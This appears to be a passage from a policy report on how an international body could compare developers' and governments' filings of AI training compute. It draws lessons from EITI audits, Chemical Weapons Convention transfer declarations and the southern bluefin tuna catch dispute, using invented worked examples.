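Katherine Lay reported for the campaign group ONE that Nigeria's NEITI had recovered $443 million of the $2.6 billion that companies owed from 1999 to 2008. EITI later put recoveries from the 2009–2011 audits at $2.4 billion out of $9.8 billion. In March 2025 NEITI's head, Ogbonnaya Orji, put recoveries since 2021 at $4.85 billion, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025). NEITI has an interest in reporting large recoveries, and companies might have paid some of the money anyway. Auditors probably found most of the early debt by recalculating what companies owed, since comparing company and government reports for 1999 to 2004 left only $16 million unexplained.

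Publicity seems to have helped. Orji said that after NEITI named the debtors in its 2020 report, companies rushed to pay and the number in debt fell from 77 to 51, according to Realnews Magazine's *FG recovered N2.6trn revenue from oil coys*. Government agencies were less responsive. Humphrey Asobie, an outgoing NEITI chair, complained that the oil regulator had frustrated efforts to recover unpaid royalties. The regulator said that companies owed more than the audits had found, but would not give the new figure, according to SweetCrudeReports. The News Nigeria (2018) reported that NEITI's then head said in 2018 that most of the problems its audits had raised were still unresolved.

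### The Democratic Republic of Congo

The Congolese report for 2008 and 2009 showed a gap of about $70 million between companies' payments and the government's receipts. This was about 9% of the $771 million that EITI said the government had received from oil and mining. The true gap may have been larger, because fewer than a quarter of the country's mining companies had filed. Bawden (2012), in *Congo probe into mining companies' disappearing tax payments*, reports that EITI could not identify a single cause. Data from both sides were missing or poor, and some mining companies had presented false evidence of payment. The prime minister ordered the attorney general to investigate, but EITI's account of Congolese reforms in late 2013 mentions no result.

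The figures for 2010 led to a separate case, in which mining companies had paid $88 million to a revenue agency called DGRAD. The agency agreed that it had collected the money, but VOA reported that after six months of inquiries it had still not proved that the money reached the national treasury. Comparing payments with receipts would have shown a match, so investigators found the problem only by checking whether the agency had passed the money on.

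By September 2013 government inspectors had traced $62 million and were still looking for $26 million. In a press release that EITI republished, a Congolese human rights group protested that the government had not suspended the agency's managers and that prosecutors had apparently not opened a case. Three months later EITI said the inspectors had "recovered" $70 million, a stronger claim than saying they had traced it.

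The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) suspended the Democratic Republic of the Congo in April 2013 after the country twice failed a review of its compliance. The next reports were better, covering 143 companies, up from 58, and government inspectors audited every state account that received oil or mining revenue. But in 2021 the country's chief finance inspector said that the central bank could not account for $530 million that the state mining company claimed to have paid, according to Mining Weekly's *DRC anti-graft chief says $530m mining payments missing*.

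### Smaller gaps

In the first Philippine report, on payments made in 2012, the gap between company and government figures shrank when officials looked for missing paperwork. The provisional gap was 2.87 billion pesos ($64 million). By February 2015 it had fallen to 58 million pesos ($1.3 million), well under 1% of the total, as Rappler's *Discrepancy in revenue from extraction firms less than 1%* reports. One agency, the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples, accounted for almost 90% of the remaining gap. Its records came from many offices outside the capital.

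The low figure is weak evidence about companies that stayed out. Only 36 of the 52 invited companies took part, and the largest coal producer declined. A company with something to hide could refuse, because Philippine law barred the tax bureau from disclosing a taxpayer's information without consent.

In Liberia, a small discrepancy between company and government reports exposed a fraud. AmLib United Minerals reported an income tax payment of $100,000 that the government said it had never received. According to EITI, the company investigated, found "a clear-cut case of fraud", paid the government and took legal action. Dual reporting worked here because the two reports differed and the company wanted to know why. In Mongolia, the first report showed a 20% gap between company and government figures, which raised doubts about accounting in both government and industry. The gap shrank each year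 as they improved their procedures.

A country can comply with EITI without resolving the differences between company and government figures, as long as its report identifies them, explains them where possible and recommends remedies. This encourages governments to publish embarrassing figures, but it leaves punishment to those same governments.

### Cost and delay

Ravat's 2019 review cites a median cost of about $370,000 for running EITI in a country. The administrator's fee averaged $100,000 to $125,000 per report, or $4 million to $5 million a year across all countries. These figures exclude much of the time companies and agencies spent on their own filings, which Ravat could not estimate.

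Administrators often compared 20 to 30 types of payment for 50 to 100 companies, even though checking the smallest payments could cost more than the payments themselves. The differences they found were mostly errors of data entry, timing or classification, even in Norway and the United Kingdom, and seldom anything more serious.

Reports appeared on average about 18 months after the end of the year they covered, and this delay had not shortened since 2014. At that pace, an international body would publish its comparison of the invented 2027 filings in mid-2029, two years after the spring run ended. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then. An AI body would have far fewer entries to compare, so it should work much faster, at least when both parties answer its questions.

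### The move towards routine publication

Ravat also questioned whether comparing company and government reports still made sense. EITI dates from a time when even basic data on oil and mining taxes were scarce. Many companies now file and pay their taxes online, and the system creates one electronic record of both the payment and its receipt. Ravat called the comparison "moot" in such cases, because the administrator would be taking both figures from the same record.

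The review proposed letting countries stop matching company and government figures if EITI's board agreed. National staff would compile the government's figures, the state auditor would approve them, and someone would check unusual items and read the companies' audited accounts. The money saved could pay for analysis of licences, contracts and company ownership. Ravat thought this analysis had become more useful to readers than lists of clerical errors.

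EITI was already moving in this direction. In 2018 its board had backed routine publication, in which governments and companies put the data on their own websites as they produce them. The 2019 edition of the EITI Standard made this the default, and the 2023 edition kept it. In the foreword to *Bridging the gap*, EITI's executive director, Mark Robinson, wrote that annual reports had been costly and that people consistently underused the data. Nigeria, however, still compared companies' figures with agencies' figures in its report for 2021, which NEITI presented in 2024.

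The case for dropping the comparison is much weaker for AI. A single record of an online tax payment is fairly trustworthy because a bank moved the money, but nothing similar supports a FLOP total that a ministry copied from the developer's form.

### Did EITI change conduct?

The findings are mixed. *Critical Reflections on 15 Years of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* introduces a collection of studies from about 2017. One of them, by Corrigan, found that joining EITI had no significant effect on control of corruption but raised income per person. Villar and Papyrakis found that corruption in Zambia fell significantly, mainly in the early stages of the scheme. Malden found that EITI made countries more attractive for mining investment. Öge found that governments in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan undermined independent campaigners by co-opting or harassing them, and that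 civil rights did not improve after the countries joined.

Countries choose whether and when to join EITI, so it is hard to know how much of any change to credit to it. Magno and Gatmaytan found that countries with weak rule of law and a reputation for corruption were more likely to meet EITI's requirements, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking better. Shaxson concluded that EITI did not drive Nigeria's reforms. A reforming government was already in office, and the audits stalled after its push for reform weakened. Researchers who compared Nigeria before and after it joined could easily mistake the government's effect for EITI's.

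None of these results isolates the effect of comparing two reports. EITI also publishes data, brings campaigners into meetings with ministers and gives governments a label that investors recognise, and any reduction in corruption could be due to those instead. The case histories are better evidence of what comparison does, and they suggest that it is good at finding bad bookkeeping and occasionally finds fraud.

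### How far the comparison with AI holds

The company and the government each record an oil payment, and usually a bank does too, but the developer may be the only one with detailed records of a training run. The government receives nothing when the run ends, so it has no reason of its own to record it. Its other sources, such as meter readings and permits, show much less about a run than a bank statement does about a payment.

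Companies and governments in EITI also have some reason to expose each other's mistakes, because a company that has paid its taxes wants credit for them and a finance ministry wants its money. Individual officials may steal, as people feared in Congo, but the treasury still loses when a payment goes missing. A government that wants to shield its AI developer has no similar reason to expose errors in the developer's reports. EITI's record therefore probably makes dual-channel reporting look more effective than it would be for AI runs with military value.

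EITI also relies on publicity. Its reports are public, campaigners help to oversee them, and naming debtors in Nigeria seems to have brought in money. An AI body that kept filings confidential could still publish the number of discrepancies and how long each had remained unresolved, but that would put less pressure on a developer than being named in a newspaper.

The last difference may favour AI. Each EITI country runs its own process, chooses what counts as material and appoints the administrator, and the results are uneven. EITI's own reviews from 2016 to 2018 rated 57% of countries less than satisfactory on the completeness of their reports and 71% on the reliability of their data. An AI treaty could set one threshold and one tolerance for everyone, and the treaty body could have its own staff compare the reports. But governments accepted EITI partly because it gave them local control,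 and the United States and China would probably be harder to persuade than the countries that joined it.

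## Why do honest filings disagree, and how often?

The accountants who compared company and government figures for EITI mostly found clerical errors. There is also a long record of paired reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and these disagree far more often. When a company exports certain chemicals from one member country to another, both governments must declare the trade to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. OPCW staff then compare the two declarations.

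The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and the chemicals used in the last stage of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with commercial uses, for instance in flame retardants and cosmetics. For these two lists, each government declares once a year how much of each chemical it traded with each country.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can arise when one government declares a trade above a set quantity and the other declares nothing, or when their figures differ by more than that quantity. That quantity is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

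| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The figures for 2022 come from OPCW (2024) and those for 2023 from OPCW (2025). Concealment is unlikely to explain most of these discrepancies, since those for 2023 involved 89 of the treaty's 193 members. But the annual reports do not break the totals down by cause, so outsiders cannot tell how many are innocent.

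Inspections also suggest that compliant countries file poor declarations. In 2024 inspectors visited 200 industrial sites and recorded no uncertainties, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Mistakes in declarations also led inspectors to visit three sites that were not open to inspection.

The record for Schedule 1 is much better. Governments declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both sides had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiving country reported the other, a mismatch rate of about 3%. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each Schedule 1 transfer. Its staff therefore compare a small number of individual shipments instead of annual totals. The two governments have probably also been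 in touch before the shipment leaves, so their declarations are less independent.

Large training runs are rare and distinct, like Schedule 1 transfers, so an AI body should be able to do better than 70%. The comparison is imperfect because both reporters in chemical trade are states, each with its own companies and customs officers, and neither supervises the other. Chemicals are also easier to measure, since people at both ends can weigh a shipment.

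### What goes wrong in chemical trade

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists the main causes of discrepancies. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes or litres, and "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in countries that use a comma as the decimal mark. Officials also misidentify chemicals, many of which have similar names. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can create a discrepancy in both years.

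Some declarations disagree even though both governments followed the rules. The treaty requires governments to declare mixtures containing more than 30% of certain chemicals, but they may choose a lower limit. In one example, the exporting country counts every mixture above 10% and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing country uses the 30% limit and declares 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne gap exceeds the one-tonne tolerance for that chemical.

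In another example, a government misapplies the reporting threshold. It asks each company to report only if that company exported at least a tonne, but the rules require it to apply the threshold to all companies' combined exports. So it declares 1.2 tonnes, while its trading partner declares 2.6.

The guidance also gives a longer example in which country A exports two Schedule 3 chemicals (numbers 16 and 17 on the list) to country B. The amounts are in tonnes.

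| | A's exports as declared | B's imports as declared | Gap | A's exports as corrected | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical 16 | 55 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Chemical 17 | "<30" (actually 11) | 32 | None recorded | 31 | 1 |

The OPCW's staff write to both countries about the 35-tonne gap. A checks its records and finds that 20 tonnes it had declared as chemical 16 were really chemical 17. After the correction both gaps are below 30 tonnes, so the discrepancy disappears. A must still amend its declaration for chemical 17, because the corrected figure of 31 tonnes is above the threshold.

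One mistake had distorted both lines, but only one line produced a warning. The correction leaves 15 tonnes of chemical 16 unexplained, but the body asks no more questions because that amount is within its tolerance.

### The reply form

To explain a discrepancy, a government fills in a spreadsheet, choosing a cause from a drop-down menu and entering the quantity affected and the corrected total. If it selects a drafting error, it agrees that the staff may treat the new figure as an amendment to its declaration. If it selects a shipment that crossed the year's end, the staff deduct the quantity from the discrepancies for both years and leave the declarations unchanged. It can also select "not identified", which means that it has checked its data and found no error.

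The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* recommends eight steps for finding the cause of a discrepancy. A government should first check its own records, then customs data and the companies involved, and only then consult the other country. Some governments cannot share trade details even with their trading partner, because domestic law protects commercial secrets. OPCW staff give each discrepancy a unique code so that officials can discuss it without revealing confidential information.

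An AI body could use a similar form, and the standard causes would help show which rules confuse people. But the form relies on the government's word, and someone who had lied could also select "drafting error". Amendments are not always innocent. Syria amended its first chemical weapons declaration 20 times. Its additions included a production facility and four research facilities that it had not previously declared, according to the OPCW.

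Shared definitions have not been enough to reduce the chemical discrepancies. In 2008 members agreed that import and export mean the physical movement of a chemical into or out of a country, excluding transit, but the decision left governments free to collect the data in their own ways. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) found that the most common causes of discrepancies for 2015 were still differences in national rules and in how governments collected data. Nine years after the decision, the survey still had to include a question on whether governments had adopted it.

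The 33 most traded chemicals got new customs codes in 2017. The survey calls the codes unique, but its table gives two chemicals the same code, and the handbook lists this pair as a possible source of confusion. In October 2024, officials from 16 countries were still meeting in Madrid to compare ways of resolving discrepancies (OPCW, 2025). An AI agreement would involve fewer countries and companies, so it could more easily require every country to use the same wording in its reporting rules.

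### What counts as one training run

The boundaries of a training run can be less clear than those of a chemical shipment. Developers increasingly update their models continuously or train them in several stages, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say makes it less clear what counts as a separate training run. Their study for the European Commission's research service, *Training Compute Thresholds*, also found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model.

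Later stages of training can account for much of the difference between two honest totals. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after the long first stage. If a developer reported only the first stage of such a model's training and its government counted every stage, the government's total would be 25% higher.

The European Union has tried to settle this with guidelines that require developers to count the first stage, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by other models), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that further training by the original developer always belongs to the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one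 only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If two governments drew this line differently, one could file one run and the other two runs for the same work.

Failed runs are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains for three weeks, discovers a fault in the data and starts again. Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, which seems to leave out the first three weeks. The broader definition in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would include them. A government that estimates the total from electricity use will include the failed attempt whichever definition applies, unless the developer tells it about the failure.

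The start date depends on similar choices. A developer might report the day of the first full-scale training step, while a ministry might report a date two weeks earlier, when tests raised power use. The two could also include a run that lasts from December to February in different years' filings, as can happen with a chemical shipment that is at sea on New Year's Eve.

Runs spread over several countries could cause the largest discrepancies. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer carries out a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with 0.9 × 10²⁶ in one country and 0.7 × 10²⁶ in another. The developer reports the run, but each government sees only the part on its own territory, which is below the threshold, and reports nothing. If a developer instead has its headquarters in one country and its cluster in another, both governments might report the whole run, and the body might then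 count it twice.

### Matching entries without a shared identifier

Before the body can compare two totals, it has to know that they describe the same run. A developer may file a run under an internal code name, while the government files it under the data centre's address. The body would then have to match the two filings by site, dates and number of chips.

This works well if a cluster carries out one large run at a time, but badly if the developer divides the cluster between projects. The developer might then report two runs of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the government reports a single run of 3.4 × 10²⁶. A program that matched entries one to one would flag a large discrepancy and a missing run, even though the totals are equal.

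In one example from the OPCW's handbook, country A declares an import of 60 tonnes of a chemical from country B, which declares no export. Country C declares an export of 60 tonnes of the same chemical to A, which declares no import from C. Both discrepancies may come from a single shipment with the wrong country on one form, so the handbook advises officials to look at all their discrepancies together. But if staff at an AI body are allowed to combine and rearrange entries until the totals agree, they may explain away a training run that one party really did omit.

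A shared run number would remove most of this uncertainty. But if the developer gives the number to its government before either files, the state filing no longer shows that the government found the run independently.

The body could instead give each large cluster a permanent number. Both parties would file under that number with their own start and end dates, and the body would assign a run number after both filings had arrived. This would not help with an undeclared cluster, which would have no number.

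### Two ways of counting the same run

A developer often calculates training compute from the design of the model, while a government can more easily estimate it from the hardware. For a standard language model, the developer's formula is

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in training. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

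Consider a second invented case, with a model of 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The developer calculates

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Its government knows that the cluster has 20,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that it was busy for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). It assumes that the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed, a share known as utilisation. Its estimate is

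20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The government's figure is 2.6 times the developer's, and both calculations are correct. The table shows one innocent explanation. These amounts are also invented.

| What the chips did in the 90 days | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final version of the first training stage | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Later training stages | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Abandoned attempts | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
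| Answering users and other work | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

The developer counted the first row, and the government counted all four rows. Neither filed the total for both training stages, 3.0 × 10²⁵, which most regulators would probably want. If abandoned attempts count, the correct figure is 4.2 × 10²⁵.

Suppose the reporting threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's own count is well below that, so it has no duty to file, but the government reports a run above the threshold. The international body receives a state filing with no matching firm filing, which looks the same as a developer hiding a run. Under the table's figures, the developer was right not to report, even if abandoned attempts count. But if those attempts had used 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other work only 1.0 × 10²⁵, the run would have totalled 5.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer's duty to report would have depended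 on whether abandoned attempts count.

The government's assumption about utilisation matters just as much. If it had assumed that the chips averaged 30% of their maximum speed, its estimate would have been 4.7 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. At 50%, it would have been 7.8 × 10²⁵. A ministry that has not measured utilisation should file a range, because it can't honestly file a single number.

The developer's formula can also be misapplied. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N should include only that part. If the invented model had a trillion parameters and used 200 billion for each token, applying the formula to all of them would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, five times too much. The value entered for D can also be wrong. A developer that trains twice on the same ten trillion tokens has processed 20 trillion, but an employee filling in a form might enter ten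 trillion.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. They call this dual reporting, meaning two methods in one company's report rather than reports from two parties. It would help a dual-channel scheme considerably, because the body could compare the developer's hardware estimate with the government's and ask the developer alone to explain why its own two figures differ. Erben and colleagues say a gap between the developer's estimates may point to a false report, but as the table shows, it may also come from ordinary work on the same chips.

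### Checking a filing against itself

Belfield proposes comparing compute, data, duration and expected capability within one filing, which can catch some of these problems before the body opens the state filing. Suppose the developer in the second case files its run despite being below the threshold. It reports 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 trillion tokens, 90 days and 20,000 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the reported total implies a utilisation of only 15%. The body can then ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

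If the developer had reported 35 days instead of 90, the figures would have been consistent, because 20,000 chips at 40% of their maximum speed perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days. The body would then need the government's evidence that the cluster was busy for longer. The state filing is most useful here for showing how long the cluster was busy, which the ministry can learn from an electricity meter. The body can calculate the consequences itself.

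Capability is the weakest of the four checks. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But they note that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and that compute is a poor predictor of results on individual tasks. A developer with an unusually good method would look the same as one that had understated its compute. The check might still catch a tenfold gap, but probably not the 2.6-fold gap in the invented case.

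### Why innocent mismatches matter

Frequent honest mismatches make it hard for the body to recognise a false filing. Suppose it receives 1,000 pairs of filings, one party has filed falsely in 20 of them (2%), and 60% of those false pairs produce a mismatch. These numbers are illustrative, as are the two rates for honest pairs in the table.

| | 30% of honest pairs mismatch | 3% of honest pairs mismatch |
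|---|---|---|
| Mismatches from false pairs | 12 | 12 |
| Mismatches from honest pairs | 294 | 29 |
| Share of mismatches that are false | 4% | 29% |

In general, if f is the share of pairs that are false, m the chance that a false pair mismatches and h the chance that an honest pair does, the share of mismatches that are false is

fm / [fm + (1 − f)h]

An investigator who opened 25 mismatches would expect to find one false filing at the higher honest rate and about seven at the lower rate. The body catches the same 12 false pairs at either rate, but its staff can take a mismatch much more seriously when most honest parties don't produce one.

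Chemical declarations mismatch about 70% of the time. If honest pairs did too, a mismatch would not be evidence of falsehood, because false pairs mismatch only 60% of the time in this example. False pairs would presumably also contain innocent errors, which would raise their rate, but honest and false pairs would still be hard to tell apart.

Workload is a smaller problem for AI reporting than these figures suggest. With 50 reportable runs a year, the body would have about 15 mismatches at the higher rate and two at the lower one, and a small staff could look into either number. The bigger danger is that people get used to mismatches. A developer that deliberately understated a run could then point out that its competitors' filings don't match either.

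Better definitions can't remove every innocent mismatch, because governments will still miss some runs that developers honestly report. The body can reduce this problem by checking which side reported more, since a developer that underreports will report less than the government does. A run that only the developer reports is no reason to suspect the developer of hiding anything.

### Definitions, identifiers and tolerances

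The treaty's definition of a run should settle the choices that caused the gap in the second case. One workable rule would count all training of a model by the same developer, including later stages, and require a separate line for abandoned attempts so that the body could include or exclude them. Each run would belong to the year it ended. For a run in several countries, the developer would divide its total by country, and each government would report the part on its territory even if that part alone was below the threshold. The governments would need to know that the parts belong together, and they would probably have to learn this from the developer.

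Even with definitions and cluster numbers in place, the body still needs a tolerance for differences between filings. The OPCW uses its declaration threshold as the tolerance. This is simple, but it treats small and large trades very differently, since a 30-tonne threshold is three-quarters of a 40-tonne trade and 0.3% of a 10,000-tonne one.

If an AI treaty copied the rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could file 1.1 × 10²⁶ for a run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ without creating a discrepancy, because the gap would be only 0.9 × 10²⁶. But two honest counts of a run of 2 × 10²⁷ would create one if they differed by 6%, which is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A percentage threshold would suit training runs better, though Britain's 1% limit for oil payments would be far too strict for a total that depends on a guess about utilisation.

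Widening the tolerance is a poor substitute for fixing the definitions. Suppose a wider tolerance cuts the honest mismatch rate from 30% to 10%, but also cuts the rate for false pairs from 60% to 30% because smaller lies now fall within it. Of 1,000 pairs, 20 of them false, the body would see 98 honest mismatches and six false ones. The share of mismatches that are false would rise only from 4% to 6%, and the body would miss half of the false pairs it would otherwise notice. Developers who know the tolerance can also understate their totals by just under that amount.

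Different fields therefore need different tolerances. The values below are illustrative, and a treaty body would have to adjust them after seeing real filings.

| Field | Why honest filings may differ | Possible tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Several buildings on one site | None, once each cluster has a number |
| Number of chips | Spare or broken chips | 5% |
| Start and end dates | Tests before the run, restarts | 7 days |
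| Total FLOP, both from hardware | Different estimates of utilisation | 25%, or the range the government files |
| Total FLOP, one from hardware and one from parameters | The two methods count different work | None until the developer has filed both estimates |

Runs near the threshold need an extra rule, since a small difference in counting can decide whether a run gets reported at all. For trades too small to require an exact figure, the OPCW lets governments either enter "<30 tonnes" or give the figure anyway. An AI treaty could go further and require both parties to list every run above a third of the threshold. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in the second case would have to list its run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The body could then ask why the two totals differ, and would have no reason to suspect a hidden run.

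## What should the international body do when the filings disagree?

Even with good definitions and tolerances, some filings will disagree. The body needs a procedure that resolves honest mistakes with little effort and catches false filings before the evidence disappears. The outline below draws on nuclear safeguards, fisheries and chemical weapons inspections, and its deadlines are illustrative.

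| Step | Deadline | Main choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the discrepancy by type and size | Day 5 | Which cases are urgent |
| Ask both parties to explain | Day 30 | Whether each party sees the other's figures |
| Allow corrections | Day 30 | What evidence a correction needs |
| Consult a third source | Day 60 | How much weight a rough estimate gets |
| Inspect | Day 90 | Whether the state can refuse |
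| Make a finding | Day 120 | Who has to prove what, and who can block the finding |
| Decide consequences | Day 150 | Whether staff or member states decide |

Most cases should end by day 30. Hans Blix, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) during its dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993, told the Security Council that states' reports contained many errors and that closer investigation normally cleared them up (IAEA, 1993).

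### Sorting the discrepancies

Staff should judge a gap between the filings by what would follow if the less convenient figure were true, not by the gap's size. If an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap between 0.9 and 1.1 × 10²⁶ matters more than a larger one between 0.3 and 0.6 × 10²⁶, because only the first could hide a violation.

The international body should first investigate any cluster that only one party reports. The omission may be a registration error, but it could also conceal any number of runs, including one in progress. On the first day, staff should also order both parties to preserve their records, because a developer can delete a cluster's logs in minutes.

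### Explanations and corrections

For the spring run in the first invented case, staff would ask the developer and the government how each reached its total. It is less clear whether staff should tell each party the other's figure. A party that sees the other's figure may copy it, as many companies did in Ecuador. But an honest official who saw both totals might spot a factor-of-two error at once, and a party can't properly answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

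The body could withhold the figures until both parties have explained their methods and sent their records, then show them both figures before making any finding. This adds a few weeks in simple cases. The government also eventually sees the developer's figure, which can put the developer at risk.

Either party should be able to correct its filing if it gives a reason and sends the supporting record, which the OPCW's reply form does not require. A party that corrects an error before anyone asks should face no penalty, because a penalty would give it a reason to leave the error uncorrected.

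### What happens in the meantime

The body has to use some figure while it investigates. Suppose the agreement limits each developer to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If the body uses the higher figures, it counts 4.9 × 10²⁶ for the spring and July runs, and the developer has 1.1 × 10²⁶ left. If it uses the lower figures, the developer has 4.3 × 10²⁶ left, and could go far over the limit before the inquiry ends if the higher figures are correct.

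Using the higher figure is safer for an agreement that limits training, but a hostile government could then cut a company's allowance by filing an inflated total. The body could reduce this risk by using the higher figure only to calculate the remaining allowance, and only until the day-120 deadline. It should not punish or name anyone based on a provisional figure.

A similar problem arises when the parties file before a run ends. A 120-day pause would cost the developer $240 million at the earlier example's rate of $2 million a day, even though the disagreement may come from a ministry's typing error. But if the run continues, a hundred-day run will end before the body reaches a finding. As a compromise, the body could let the run continue, require the developer to save copies of the partly trained model, and bar release until the case closes. It would order a pause only if the higher figure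 broke a limit or a party refused to hand over records.

### A third source: southern bluefin tuna

If the explanations do not resolve the disagreement, staff can check the filings against chip sales, electricity records or another outside source. A 2006 fisheries dispute shows the uses and limits of such evidence.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) divides an annual catch limit among its members, including Japan and Australia. For years it relied on the catches they reported. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, recount that a surveillance flight in December 1996 spotted at least 50 fishing vessels, 40 of them Japanese, in an area the Japanese government had closed. Members also suspected that Japanese markets were selling more of the tuna than the quotas allowed, but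 the first analysis was so uncertain that its authors withdrew it.

In 2005 Australia presented a new analysis of Japanese auction data. Australia and Japan agreed both to an independent review of the market figures and to a review of possible anomalies at Australia's tuna farms. The CCSBT's *List of Documents* (2006) for a special meeting that July includes both reviews as joint submissions by the two governments. Scrutiny of both sides probably made the market review easier for Japan to accept.

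The reviewers had to estimate catches from auction sales. Some fish bypassed the auctions, others went through two markets, and traders could keep frozen tuna for several years. The statistics also included imports and farmed fish. The panel could not agree on how to adjust for these problems, so it gave two estimates.

Both implied a very large discrepancy. Polacheck and Davies estimated the unreported catch at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. From 1994 to 2005, catches exceeded members' quotas by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 tonnes a year, when Japan's annual quota was 6,065 tonnes.

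The market data did not show who had caught the fish. Like the commission's scientists, Polacheck and Davies assumed that Japanese vessels took a large share, but they acknowledged that it was uncertain which fleets were responsible. They were not neutral, because they worked for the national science agency of Australia, which had made the accusation. But some of their evidence complicated the case, because catch rates in Japanese logbooks were close to those that observers recorded. This suggests that the vessels probably had not simply understated their catch on the regulated grounds. They may have fished out of season or reported southern bluefin as another species.

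Japan admitted much less than the estimates suggested. In March 2006 its Fisheries Agency said the fleet had exceeded its 2005 quota by 1,500 tonnes and blamed sloppy record-keeping, according to the Taipei Times (2006). The CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), a paper by Japan, raised the figure to 1,790 tonnes.

In October the commission cut Japan's quota to 3,000 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2011 and left Australia's at 5,265, according to the CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2007). Over five years Japan's cut came to 15,325 tonnes, about 12% of the estimated excess since 1994. A Japanese official said the country "had no choice but to accept", according to a Reuters story in the NZ Herald. By then Japan had given each fishing company its own quota and required a tag on every fish. Japan accepted the cut even though the members had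 not settled how much its fleet had caught.

The estimates stayed confidential. CCSBT staff later advised leaving them out of the official catch table and adding a note that members may have substantially under-reported their catch. According to the CCSBT, a performance review advised setting lower catch limits when the state of the stock is more uncertain. An AI body could likewise keep a disputed total out of its official statistics and be cautious about how much further training it allows.

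*Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Clarke, 2022), an independent study for the commission, found that several important inputs to the market formula had stayed fixed since 2006 and rested largely on expert opinion. Plausible changes to the inputs could move the result by 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes, which is too much for routine checks on a fleet that reported 6,541 tonnes in a recent season. This does not overturn the 2006 finding, because the gap then averaged 11,000 tonnes a year, although Clarke's test used more recent data.

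Japanese officials and scientists defended a revised formula. *Improvement of the estimation of Japanese southern bluefin tuna catch* (Itoh and Akiyama, 2023) updated two inputs every year and gave a range instead of a single figure. The range included Japan's reported catch, but the central estimates for 2019 to 2021 were more than 1,000 tonnes below the reported figure. If those estimates were right, Japan had reported fish it never caught. More likely, the formula is still too rough.

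The commission now relies more on tags and on documents that follow each shipment. The CCSBT (2023) used these to judge members' reported catches "reasonably accurate". For 2024, the CCSBT (2025) still lists different amounts of Australian tuna in Japan's trade statistics (5,894 tonnes) and in the shipping documents (6,765 tonnes), a gap of 13%.

An estimate of training compute from chip sales or electricity use would be similarly rough. It could justify an investigation, but the body should not substitute it for a filed total. The Tokyo fish market published sales figures that contradicted the Japanese government's reports. AI has no equivalent source, because a developer can train a model and never sell it.

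### Inspection: North Korea

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea went further than the tuna case. In May 1992 North Korea sent the agency its first declaration of nuclear material, in which it reported separating a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, puts the amount North Korea showed inspectors at less than 100 grams.

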